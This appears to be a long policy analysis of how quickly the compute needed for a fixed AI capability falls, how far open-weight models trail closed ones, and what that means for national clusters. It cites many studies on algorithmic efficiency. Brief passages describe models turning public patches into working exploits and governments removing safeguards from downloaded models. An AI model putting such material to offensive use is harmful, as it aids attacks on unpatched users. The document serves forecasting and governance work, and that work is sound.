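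| Source | Models or period | Ability | Lag behind the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | January–May 2026 | General | 4 months; 6 on the stricter test |
| AISI | Open models of January–September 2025 | Cyber | 6–10 months |
| AISI | Recent open models, mid-2026 | Cyber | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | Cyber | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | General | 93 days |
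| Raschka | Amazon Ergo, December 2026 | General | 177 days |

These figures probably make open models look closer to closed models than they are. Their developers may tune them more aggressively to public tests. *How far behind are open models* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on the public ones but eight to ten on the private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Closed companies also have not released some of their best models. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber skills of any open-weight model at its release but was significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

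The lag also fluctuates as new models appear. In October, Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the Chinese model scored 55 on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, against 58 for the best closed model. By early December, the Kimi model trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points on the company's Intelligence Index, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

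None of this measures how far behind a fixed-size cluster would be. The companies that train open-weight models can add hardware, and some may use distillation. A government that trained everything itself on old chips could take years to do what those companies do in months. But once someone publishes a model with a dangerous capability, the government can download it, remove its safeguards and run it on the national cluster. The delay therefore protects only against capabilities that no published model has.

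### Software flaws: a race that defenders can win

A software company can use a leading model to search its own code before attackers have an equally good one. According to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026, after gaining early access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. That was about as many as it had fixed in the previous 14 months combined. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits both more capable models and Mozilla's better techniques for steering them and filtering their reports. Software defenders also have an important advantage because a single fix protects every copy whose owner installs it.

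Attackers can also use a fix to find the original flaw. Anthropic gave 18 recent Firefox patches to Mythos Preview, which built working attacks from eight of them without help. Weaker models can do this too. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Attackers could therefore use a model half a year behind the frontier against people still waiting for an update.

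The leaders' early access therefore helps only if the fixes arrive in time. A browser can update itself within days, but many organizations run old systems that they cannot easily change. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, one critic of open releases notes that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. A buffer of four to seven months seems enough for Mozilla but far too short for a hospital. Defenders can gain some extra time if a company gives them a model before releasing it, as Anthropic did with Mozilla, but that is up to the company.

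### Biological weapons: a race that they may lose

A lead in capability may be worth little against biological attacks, because defenders can't protect people as quickly as they can patch software. Even if a leading model designed a vaccine in a day, people would still have to test it, manufacture it and give it to millions, while an attacker needs only one pathogen that works. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker model.

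Toner's proposals for biology therefore rely on more than better AI: screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring disease and developing vaccines that work against many pathogens. These take years to build. She thought the buffer had already begun for one capability, helping novices create known pathogens, because OpenAI had reported that its Deep Research system, released in early 2025, was close to giving meaningful help. If open-weight models trail by less than a year in biology too, that buffer may already be over. But the measurements above cover general and cyber abilities, and AISI cautions against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its cyber results.

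A government with its own cluster is harder to guard against than a novice. It can run a model on its own hardware, and the Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* points out that outsiders have little chance of detecting misuse there. It may also have laboratories that can make DNA, which would let it avoid the screening of DNA orders. Vaccines, masks and disease monitoring would still help, since they work whoever made the pathogen. But a capable model probably helps a government less than it helps an amateur, since the Soviet Union built a large biological weapons programme decades before these models existed.

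## The case that much of the measured gain does not reach a small cluster

Both arguments so far assume that when the compute requirement falls, it falls for clusters of every size. The main evidence against this comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a study from MIT. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, who predicted that cheap models would converge with expensive ones, wrote it with four colleagues. They wanted to explain a number: Ho and colleagues had estimated that training language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Which inventions produced that gain? (The study's figures here are those of its November 2025 version.)

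### Known inventions explain little at small scale

Before 2017, most language models were LSTMs, which read text one token at a time and keep a running summary of what came before. The transformer, which replaced them, processes all the tokens in a passage at once and learns how much each should influence the others.

The MIT team trained a very small transformer, with 3.6 million parameters, then swapped its modern components for older ones and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. The best modern components reduced the compute needed by a little under a factor of two. A modern optimizer, the rule that adjusts the parameters during training, saved a factor of 1.87 over a simpler one. A newer way of encoding each token's position saved a factor of 1.44, and a newer activation function 1.17. Changes to the learning-rate schedule, which sets how large the adjustments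 are at each stage, saved less than 5%.

These gains also overlap. Multiplying the separate results for four newer components predicted that together they would make a transformer 3.43 times as efficient as a 2017-style one, but the measured gain was 1.33 times. The team compares this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it may run worse than it did in a Model T because the other parts weren't designed for it. Swapping one part at a time therefore exaggerates what each part contributes.

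At this scale, the full modern transformer was only 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM. For improvements it could not test, the team used estimates from other papers of a factor of 3 for better datasets, 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens, and 2 for mixture-of-experts models, which use only a few of their many sub-networks for each token. Multiplied together, all these gains came to a factor of about 60, which left a factor of more than 350 unexplained.

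### Two changes whose benefit grows with compute

The team then trained LSTMs and transformers of increasing size. At 10^15 FLOP the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient, and at 3×10^16 it was 26 times as efficient. So the efficiency gain is not a single number but a function of compute. If the old method needs C operations to reach some loss, the new one needs

C / f(C)

where f(C) is the efficiency gain at that scale. For most of the components the team tested, f appears to be constant. For the switch from LSTM to transformer, it roughly quadrupled while compute rose thirtyfold, which is a factor of about 2.6 for each tenfold increase.

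The other scale-dependent change concerns how developers divide compute between parameters and data. A rule from 2020, known as Kaplan scaling, favoured bigger models over more data as compute grew. In 2022, the researchers who trained a model called Chinchilla found that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion. Following the older rule wastes little compute at the scale Kaplan and colleagues studied, but the waste increases at larger scales. The MIT team derived the gain from switching rules mathematically rather than by training models.

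They extended both curves to 2×10^23 FLOP, which they take as the frontier of 2025, and estimated a total gain of 21,400 times over an LSTM. The switch to the transformer accounts for a factor of 846 and the Chinchilla correction for nearly 10. The two account for 91% of the gain on a logarithmic scale, where factors that multiply can be added. Everything else they counted adds up to a combined factor of less than three. For 2012 to 2023 their total is 6,930, about a third of the figure they set out to explain.

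### How far the extrapolation reaches

The experiments covered 10^13 to 10^18 FLOP, and those with LSTMs stopped below 10^17. Applying the results at 10^23 FLOP means extrapolating by five orders of magnitude or more. Epoch AI calls this heroic and points out that the strength of the scale dependence might itself change with scale.

The result depends heavily on the slope of the extrapolation. A straight line through the two measured gains on a logarithmic graph, which rises 2.6-fold with every tenfold increase in compute, gives a gain of more than 13,000-fold at 10^23 FLOP. If the gain only doubled with each tenfold increase beyond the tested range, it would reach about 2,400-fold. The experiments used too little compute to show which estimate is closer.

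*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) provides a partial check by estimating the transformer's gain from translation results in the 2017 paper that introduced it. The best earlier English-to-French model took 7.7×10^19 FLOP to train, and the basic transformer matched it with 3.3×10^18, a gain of more than 20-fold. Comparing larger models gave about 50-fold. The MIT extrapolation to the same period gives 91-fold, so it may already be too high even when extrapolating over a much shorter distance.

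The MIT team also acknowledges that someone might find better settings for large LSTMs and narrow the gap. Something similar happened with the two optimizers. Researchers long thought the simpler one was far worse for transformers, until others showed that the difference was slight with very small batches of data. Even so, a separate study of speech models also found that transformers improve faster with scale than LSTMs. The direction of the effect seems fairly well supported, but its size at 10^23 FLOP is mostly guesswork.

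### What happens to a fixed level of capability

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute:

capability = k × log(compute) + b

A scale-dependent improvement raises k, which makes the line steeper, while other improvements raise b. The distinction matters most after the invention, when a developer with a growing budget keeps moving right along the steeper line while a fixed-size cluster stays at the same point.

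Measured algorithmic progress can grow with compute even when the algorithm stays the same. If nothing were invented after the transformer, a capability that took an LSTM 10^17 FLOP would take a transformer about a twenty-eighth of that, both at first and eight years later. But as the leaders multiplied their compute, their transformers would pull further ahead of LSTMs trained with the same budget, so a yearly comparison of the two would show steady algorithmic progress. In the MIT calculation, a series of identical modern transformers trained with growing compute appears to become 63% more efficient each year when the baseline is an LSTM, but shows no annual improvement when the baseline is an ordinary transformer.

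For the owner of a fixed-size cluster, the compute requirement then falls in steps rather than smoothly, as the crossing-time formula has it. It drops with each invention and stays level until the next. A government whose cluster falls just short of some capability might wait many years for it or reach it suddenly.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* repeats the MIT calculation with compute held at 10^18 FLOP. Efficiency rises 155-fold from 2017 to 2025 instead of 21,400-fold, and doubles about every 13 months instead of every seven. Nearly all of the 155-fold gain still comes from the single change from LSTM to transformer, and without it the doubling time is far longer.

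Forethought, a research group, infers that a hard cap on the size of training runs would work better than its advocates fear. MIRI's draft treaty justifies restricting research partly on the grounds that the compute requirement falls threefold each year. If much of that fall came from growing budgets, a cap would slow it, and governments would have less reason to police research. If governments instead let training runs keep growing, they will find it hard to suppress new methods, because a method whose advantage increases with scale becomes easier to notice as runs grow. For example, even a badly built transformer would now beat an LSTM by a wide margin.

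Forethought does not claim that future progress at fixed compute must be slow. If each new scale opens up methods that were useless below it, past progress is a poor guide to whether future progress at fixed compute will be fast or slow. Forethought also thinks the MIT study understates scale dependence by treating the gain from mixture-of-experts as a constant factor of 2. One later paper estimates a factor of 7 at 10^22 FLOP and another estimates a factor of 20 at 10^20 FLOP, and in both the gain grows with compute.

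Training compute requirements also seem to have fallen between the large inventions, though. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3 and does substantially better on the knowledge test MMLU. Both are transformers, so that architecture can't explain the difference. The Chinchilla correction and mixture-of-experts may explain part of it, but they seem unlikely to explain it all.

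### A national cluster is not small in this sense

In the MIT study, "small" means much less compute than any national cluster can provide. The study's estimate of only about a 20-fold gain at small scale is for 10^18 FLOP, which a single H100 running at 40% of its peak speed can perform in about 40 minutes. A cluster of 10,000 H100s can perform around 3×10^25 FLOP in three months, roughly 150 times the study's figure for the 2025 frontier.

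A fixed-size national cluster with thousands of modern chips can take full advantage of the transformer and the Chinchilla rule, but its gains from them will not keep growing as they can for a developer with growing budgets. The finding that algorithms have done little for small developers applies to university laboratories and hobbyists, and is mostly irrelevant to a government with a cluster of this size.

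Scale dependence would hold back the larger national clusters mainly by limiting what they gain from future inventions. A new design that brought no benefit at 3×10^25 FLOP but a tenfold gain at 10^28 would help only the largest developers, while one that began to help at 10^24 would give the cluster a good part of the gain. Nobody knows which kind will be more common, and the answer cannot be inferred from the MIT experiments because they end about seven orders of magnitude below the example cluster's compute budget.

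### DeepSeek-V3 as a test case

Sanderson and colleagues similarly distinguish compute-independent advances from compute-dependent ones, which bring little or no benefit until the model is large. In their literature review, the big gains all come from compute-dependent advances: a factor of 20 to 50 for the transformer, 7 to 11 for mixture-of-experts, and about 5 to 7 for sparse attention, in which each token draws on only some of the earlier ones. The two compute-independent advances that reduced the number of operations, rotary position encoding and layer normalization, each saved a factor of about 1.7.

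They tested some of these on two versions of GPT-2, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Sparse attention made the smaller model learn about half as efficiently and had almost no effect on the larger one. They expected this pattern, but sparse attention didn't produce a gain at either size. The results for the compute-independent group fit their expectations less well. Three of these methods together made training 3.5 times as efficient in the smaller model but only 1.8 times in the larger one. Two model sizes can't establish a trend, but if the benefit keeps shrinking as models grow, these methods aren't compute-independent, and small clusters gain more from them than large clusters do.

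Their real-world example is DeepSeek-V3, which took 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800s, a weaker version of the H100. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million GPU-hours on H100s and performed about as well or worse. Sanderson and colleagues calculate a gain of about 11 times and conclude that hardware restrictions alone cannot stop progress. They warn that the two training runs used different chips and differed in several methods. DeepSeek also did part of its arithmetic in a lower-precision format, which gets more operations out of each hour, so the number of hours does not accurately measure training compute. Some people doubt DeepSeek's numbers altogether.

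Josephson (2025), who worked on the same study, observes in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the most effective methods in DeepSeek-V3 are compute-dependent and work best at scale. The scale in question was modest, however, so this offers limited reassurance to anyone worried about small clusters. By DeepSeek's figures, a cluster of 2,000 chips, which many governments could afford, could complete the final run in about two months.

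The final training run uses only part of the compute a developer needs, because the developer must first find out what works. Josephson thinks this favours companies with a great deal of compute, since a method that helps only at scale may look useless in a small test. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, has objected that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. Josephson replies that the leading companies' "small" experiments now use dozens or hundreds of H100s. The transformer offers some support for both views. Its advantage at 10^15 FLOP was far smaller than it later became, but it was still sixfold, which is hard to miss, and its inventors needed only eight chips.

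### How GPT-2 became 600 times cheaper

Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, argues that the core learning algorithm has improved less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. He leaves out the transformer itself and the Chinchilla correction. He counts a factor of 2 or 3 for mixture-of-experts, less than 1.5 for the other components in the MIT study, and perhaps 2 for newer tricks the study did not cover.

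As a check he uses nanochat, a small language model by the researcher Andrej Karpathy. It matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs $73 to train, which is three hours on eight H100s. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. Byrnes splits the factor of 600 as follows:

| Source of the saving | Byrnes's estimate | Use to a finished cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6× | None |
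| Better learning algorithm | 5× | Yes |
| Engineering for particular chips | 2.5× | Yes, up to a ceiling |
| Better data | 8× | Yes, if the owner can get the data |

Excluding hardware leaves a factor of 100. Engineering gains stop once the chips are busy nearly all the time, and excluding them too leaves a factor of 40, or about 1.7 a year over seven years. That is well below the threefold annual fall that most of the earlier arguments use. But Byrnes offers the split as something that might be roughly right, not as a measurement, and says he wrote the post quickly and is not an expert on the subject. Nanochat is also tiny, so it does not show gains that appear only at scale.

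Byrnes suspects that some higher estimates count the same progress twice. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has put the yearly gain at around a factor of 4. Suppose a company adds chips, loses efficiency because the chips spend longer waiting for each other, and then recovers it through better engineering. Byrnes would count this recovery as part of the gain from more compute, and thinks Amodei may be counting it as a better algorithm. If Byrnes is right, part of the leading companies' apparent progress only makes up for efficiency they lost by adding chips, and a cluster that never grows doesn't need it.

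One reader of the post objected that the MIT study tested six innovations while the field had produced more than forty, many of them used in DeepSeek's and Moonshot's models. A co-author of the study replied that most of these came after the period it covers. Another reader objected that Byrnes sets aside reasoning training, in which a model learns by trial and error on problems with checkable answers. A small model with this training can match a larger one without it, which is an efficiency gain by the usual definition. One estimate cited in the MIT study puts the gain at ten times the pre-training compute. Byrnes thinks the effect is important but hard to express as efficiency. Leaving it out, however, makes the progress of the last few years look slower than it was.

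Reasoning training may also require a minimum scale. A model has to solve a problem sometimes before training can reinforce the successful attempts, and Forethought cites work in which the performance of small models levelled off far below that of larger ones. Such a minimum would prevent a hobbyist from getting the gain, but probably not a cluster that can train a model the size of DeepSeek-V3.

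### Better data as the missing cause

Data is the largest factor in Byrnes's table, an idea he takes from Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). Millidge's main example is Qwen3, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Its architecture and training set-up are almost identical to those of Llama 2 from 2023, yet it performs far better. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 was trained on enormous amounts of synthetic data (text written by other models), including mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions close to what benchmarks test.

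AI companies spend heavily on training data. Scale AI and Surge AI, which hire people to write and label it, each have revenue of around $1 billion, and Millidge believes most of it comes from the large AI developers. They pay doctors and scientists to write questions with worked answers, and build copies of popular websites on which models can practise. Millidge admits he has no detailed evidence, and proposes training old and new architectures on old and new data with equal compute as a test.

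*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published in September 2026, reports nearly that experiment. The researchers took a public training recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on combinations of them with up to 10^19 FLOP, and scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. Changing both together made it about 15 times as efficient over the six years, or 1.57 times per year. That is only a third of the product of the two separate gains, so here too the gains overlap.

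Gains from data may depend on scale in the opposite direction, which weakens the case that small clusters miss out. A small model has limited capacity, so the quality of its training text matters a great deal. The researchers think a large model may have capacity to spare and do better with more text of lower average quality. Forethought cites a paper that reaches the same conclusion, that filtering helps when compute is scarce but eventually does harm as compute grows. The leading companies' very large models might therefore gain less from careful selection of web text than a national cluster's smaller models do. Nobody has yet repeated the experiment at a scale that could settle this.

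The effect also depends on how capability is measured. The MIT study measures loss on a fixed body of text, which better training data improves only slightly, and this may be one reason data plays such a small part in its accounts. Training on data chosen to resemble a benchmark raises scores on it. Millidge remarks that Llama 2 probably knows more than Qwen3 about obscure forum posts from 2008, but benchmarks don't test that knowledge. A government that wanted a model for some unusual military purpose could not count on data that others had chosen to resemble benchmarks, and might have to pay for its own. Producing that data takes money and experts rather than chips, so a fixed cluster would not necessarily limit the supply.

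### How much distillation saves

Distillation is the most direct way to benefit from a stronger model. DistilBERT used 3% of its teacher's compute, a saving of more than 30-fold, but it was a small model in a field with much simpler tests. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether companies with a tenth of the leaders' compute can make up the difference, and covers newer cases.

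DeepSeek distilled its reasoning model R1, which uses 37 billion parameters for each token, into several smaller Qwen models. The version with 7 billion parameters scored 92.8% on a mathematics benchmark, close to R1's 97.3%, but only 49.1% on graduate-level science questions, compared with R1's 71.5%. The version with 1.5 billion scored 33.8% on the science questions. Distillation therefore saves far more for some narrow skills than for broad ability. Epoch AI guesses that it can save several-fold over a wide range of tasks, but probably not tenfold, and would be surprised by a model a hundred times smaller that kept all of the original's abilities.

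The teaching material takes little compute to make. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, or some 4 billion tokens. At two operations per parameter per token, generating them with R1 takes around 3×10^20 operations. The example cluster of 10,000 H100s could do this in less than half an hour, even at 2% of its peak speed. R1's weights are public, so this doesn't require any company's permission.

But copying finished answers has limits. Epoch AI cites the researcher Nathan Lambert, who argues that a model with broad reasoning skills usually needs large-scale trial-and-error training of its own. A national team would have to build the practice environments for this training and use cluster time to run it. Distilled models may also do well on popular benchmarks but worse on other tasks, particularly those that require a lot of factual knowledge.

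### What the leaders can withhold

All these gains depend on access, which Heim and Pilz assumed. A leading company could keep its best models for itself or for chosen customers, restrict who may use the outputs of its other models, and publish nothing about its methods. A national team would then lose some or all of the gains.

Mertens and colleagues find that, below the frontier, techniques private to one developer and techniques shared across the field contributed equally to efficiency. If equal means that each multiplied efficiency by the same factor, then as a rough estimate, a team with only the shared techniques would see its compute requirement fall about sevenfold instead of 50-fold. The loss would be considerable, but a sevenfold fall is still large for a cluster that has added no chips.

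Many training methods are also public. DeepSeek described in detail how it trained V3. Every recipe and text collection in the 2019–2025 experiment was public, so a team with no access to secret methods could have achieved that 15-fold gain. Competitors also often work out methods that a company has not disclosed. According to Epoch AI, academics came fairly close to matching AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its unveiling, before its developers had published the details. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, several other companies produced reasoning models of their own within months.

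Copying is still slower and more expensive than it sounds. The copier has to find out which details matter and then complete its own training run, which may take three months while the leaders move on. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more compute for experiments than for final runs, even though they can read everything the field publishes. Epoch AI also notes that the leaders read DeepSeek's papers too and have more compute to exploit the ideas in them. It concludes that efficiency probably can't make up for a tenfold compute disadvantage at the frontier. But a government that only wants to reach a past capability doesn't have to keep up with the leaders.

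A company that sells access to its models cannot easily stop others from training on their outputs. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's answers. MiniMax alone may have collected about 100 billion tokens, 25 times as many as DeepSeek used to distil R1. A company can close the accounts it catches doing this, or decline to sell its strongest model. A national team would then have to use open-weight models, which in early 2026 trailed the best closed ones by only four months on Epoch AI's index.

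That supply depends on a handful of companies whose release policies change. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg called open models the path forward in 2024. Meta later backed away from them, then indicated that it would eventually release open versions again. Alibaba keeps its best models closed. Baidu had been committed to closed models but began publishing weights after DeepSeek's success. Some of these companies may eventually find it too expensive to give models away.

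If all of them stopped, governments would still have the models they had already downloaded. They could keep distilling from those models and improving the students with better data, but the teachers would no longer improve. To go much beyond the teachers, a national team would need its own experiments and trial-and-error training, both of which take cluster time away from the final run.

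## How fast the compute needed for a fixed capability falls

The estimates Barnett cites range from a 3-fold to a 60-fold fall each year, which means the compute requirement halves about every eight months at the slowest rate and every two months at the fastest. That range is too wide to plan around. The estimates differ partly because researchers use different methods, study different years and count different parts of training. Some also measure something closer to frontier progress than to the catch-up progress that matters for a fixed-size cluster.

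### Threefold a year, from 2012 to 2023

The usual starting point is a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues of 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. They fitted a scaling law in which the same number of parameters and tokens yields better performance each year, and found that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives their 95% interval as 4.5 to 14.3 months. This means the requirement fell by a factor of 2.7 per year, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.4. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6 from a 2024 study, which appears to be the same interval. According to Epoch AI, a later calculation with updated data left the central estimate at about 3 but widened the interval to between 1.5 and 64.

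This figure is now mostly of historical interest. It covers pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, but not post-training, the later stages in which a model learns to follow instructions and reason. The data also end before the first reasoning models appeared in 2024.

### Separating better methods from more compute

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, uses test scores instead of loss. No single benchmark covers a long enough period, since most go from too hard to too easy within a year or two. The researchers therefore put 1,324 scores, from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, on one scale by assuming that

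score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α sets how steeply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50% on it. Many of the models have scores on several of the same benchmarks, so finding the values that best fit all the scores at once makes it possible to compare even two models with no benchmark in common. GPT-4's estimated capability is 1.60, and that of GPT-5, released about two and a half years later, is 2.65.

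The next step uses the straight line from the same paper, capability = k × log(compute) + b, where k is the capability that extra compute buys and b is the quality of the methods. If a year's progress raises b by Δb, a developer can reach the same capability with less compute:

k × log(old compute) + b = k × log(new compute) + b + Δb

With natural logarithms, this rearranges to

old compute / new compute = exp(Δb / k)

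k is hard to estimate because newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so a line fitted through all of them credits compute with some of the gains from better methods. The researchers therefore estimated k within families of models that share algorithms and data but differ in compute. They had enough data for only three families, Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models in each. The average k was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6, each year.

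So the answer depends heavily on twelve models from one company. An error in k also counts twice. It changes the number that Δb is divided by, and it changes Δb itself, because if compute buys less capability, better methods must explain more of the observed progress. Frontier capability rose by about 0.55 units a year while training compute grew about fivefold. Subtracting the part due to compute, which is k × ln 5, gives an approximate rule:

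annual factor ≈ exp(0.55 / k) / 5

With k at 0.168, the rule gives a factor of 5.3. The factor rises to 7.6 if k is 10% lower and falls to 3.9 if k is 10% higher. Llama 3.1 has a k of only 0.12, which gives a factor of about 20. The paper's results for the three families are 5-fold, 4-fold and 20-fold, and they range from 1 to 50 when the statistical uncertainty in b is included. The researchers are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure, but they could not explain it and had no strong reason to leave it out.

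They also estimated the rate in three other ways. Estimating k from all the models together gives 2.7-fold a year, which is probably too low for the reason above. A regression on compute and release date gives 20-fold, with a 95% interval of 7 to 40, but compute and date have risen together, so their effects are hard to separate. Finally, they tracked the least compute anyone had needed to reach each of several narrow bands of capability. These estimates ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about 10, and the researchers put them in an appendix because they considered them unreliable.

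### The cheapest model at each score

Aaron Scher, a governance researcher at MIRI, thinks the last of these methods deserves more trust because it is the simplest and measures catch-up progress directly. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) summarizes his analysis of models from 2023 to 2025. He took training compute from Epoch AI's database and capability from Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which at that time averaged ten benchmarks. For every fifth score from 5 to 60, he found the first model to reach it and each later model that did so with less compute than any before. He then fitted a straight line to these models' compute over time, on a logarithmic scale, to get the annual fall for that score.

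At seven of the twelve scores, the requirement fell between 9-fold and 26-fold a year. The other five results ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold. The median of all twelve was 16-fold. Scher also calculated a weighted mean of 57-fold, which he rounds to 60. He gave more weight to the scores he trusted more and none to the highest three, where only two models had set records.

Much of the gap between 16 and 57 comes from a single score, 45 points, where the 30,000-fold figure is based on six models released within seven months. Without that score, the same weights give a mean of about 25-fold, so the median seems the safer summary.

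As a check, Scher compared two Alibaba models. Qwen2.5-72B has 72 billion parameters and was trained on 18 trillion tokens, which took 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP by the 6 × N × D rule, or 8.6 × 10^24 with the 10% Scher added for post-training. About seven and a half months later, Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token. It scored higher and took 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP, 11 times less. An 11-fold reduction should take 7.1 months if compute requirements fall 57-fold a year, and more than ten months if they fall 16-fold a year. This pair alone implies about 47-fold a year, although Scher chose it partly because both models were unusually efficient for their time.

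The newer model reasons at length before it answers, but it needed only about a third as many operations as the older model to complete the index, counting two operations per active parameter for each token. It wrote about 60 million tokens, compared with 8.5 million for the older model, and the run cost roughly $38 instead of $3.40. Those prices are a misleading guide to compute because each token from the newer model takes far fewer operations. Before post-training, the two models also scored about the same on another set of tests, so reasoning can't account for the whole saving.

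### Objections to Scher's figure

One reader suspected that including Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 had inflated the results. Both used a lot of compute for what they could do, which makes almost any later model look like a large advance. Scher reran the analysis without them. The weighted mean fell to 44-fold, and the median stayed at 16-fold. The reader withdrew the claim but still considered the method unreliable, since some versions of it produced factors in the quadrillions. Scher replied that he had no confidence in any particular number but was confident that the rate was well above threefold, and the reader agreed that it was.

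Errors in the data tend to push this method's results upwards. It picks out the models with the lowest recorded compute, so a mistakenly low estimate can set a record, while a mistakenly high one usually changes nothing. Before correcting some mistakes in the database, Scher was getting figures like 200-fold. The database also lacks good estimates for many closed models. OpenAI's o1 may have reached Grok 3's level earlier and with less compute, and including it would have made the fall at that level less steep.

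Developers may also have tuned newer models to the tests, and some test questions may have leaked into training data. Scher accepts both as important limitations. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* offers some evidence on how much tuning matters. It estimates capability once using benchmarks that leading companies report and once using benchmarks they don't. Estimates from the reported benchmarks were only 0.12 units higher, a difference that could be due to chance. With k at 0.168, that difference equals about a factor of two in compute. Even if all of it had built up over two years, correcting for it would lower a rate of 16-fold a year only to about 11-fold.

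Training compute also excludes the computation a reasoning model does while it answers. Scher thinks this matters little for catastrophic risk, because most tasks cost so little to run. In one paper he cites, language models developed working cyberattacks for about $24 per attack. The reader answered that running costs matter for the hardest tasks today's models can do. A government with thousands of chips could probably afford those costs, at least for a few important tasks.

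After weighing his own results against earlier work, Scher settled on 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

### Task length as the measure of capability

Whitfill and colleagues measured capability by time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR, an organization that tests AI models, found that this length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. The calculation is

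growth from methods = (growth of time horizon / 0.454) − growth of training compute

where each growth rate is the yearly change in the natural logarithm. The 0.454 comes from two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, in which ten times more compute made the time horizon about 2.8 times longer. To double the horizon every seven months with compute alone, developers would have had to increase it about 14-fold a year. They actually increased it about fourfold, so better methods must have supplied the remaining factor of 3.5. The 95% interval runs from 1.9 to 37.

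This estimate includes post-training, and task length is closer to practical usefulness than a test score is. But the estimate depends on only two model families and reflects frontier progress more than catch-up progress.

The estimate also depends on the years chosen. Tadepalli cites a newer METR finding that the time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. If compute grew 4.5-fold a year, the same formula gives about 16-fold a year, which matches Scher's median. The match may be a coincidence, because the 0.454 in the formula comes from models without reasoning training. If compute lengthens the time horizon more for reasoning models, the true rate is lower.

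### When developers differ

Most of the statistical estimates assume that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that this can distort the result in either direction. If the developers with the most compute also have the best methods, the estimates overstate the effect of compute and understate progress. If developers with less compute compensate with better methods, the estimates overstate progress. Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study and works at Epoch AI, admits that the objection might be devastating. Progress could be as much as nine times slower on a logarithmic scale than his study found, or about 1.13-fold a year instead of threefold.

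Mertens and colleagues reduce this problem by estimating each developer's efficiency separately. They found that methods shared across the field multiplied effective compute by 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024, or about 3.5-fold a year. On a test of difficult mathematics, the gain was 11-fold, or a little over fourfold a year. They also found some sign, though not a statistically significant one, that developers of smaller models get more out of their compute, which would make the older estimates too high.

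Their data also show why Scher's figures are so much higher. Among major developers, the compute needed for a fixed, modest score fell 50-fold in little more than two years at most, or at least sixfold a year. When small developers were included, it fell nearly 8,000-fold, or about 60-fold a year. The shared rate describes a typical developer, while the faster rates follow the most efficient model at each moment. A government could expect the faster rates only if its team kept matching the world's best developer of small models, and most governments would have trouble recruiting such a team.

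### Controlled experiments give lower rates

Training old and new recipes side by side avoids much of this guesswork. The September 2026 experiments in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* showed a gain of only 1.57-fold a year. Gundlach gets a similar figure in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, using records from a public contest. Contestants train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight H100s. They document every record, so Gundlach could estimate how many operations each one took. Almost all of the speed-up since 2024 came from doing fewer operations, and better use of the hardware contributed only a factor of 1.1.

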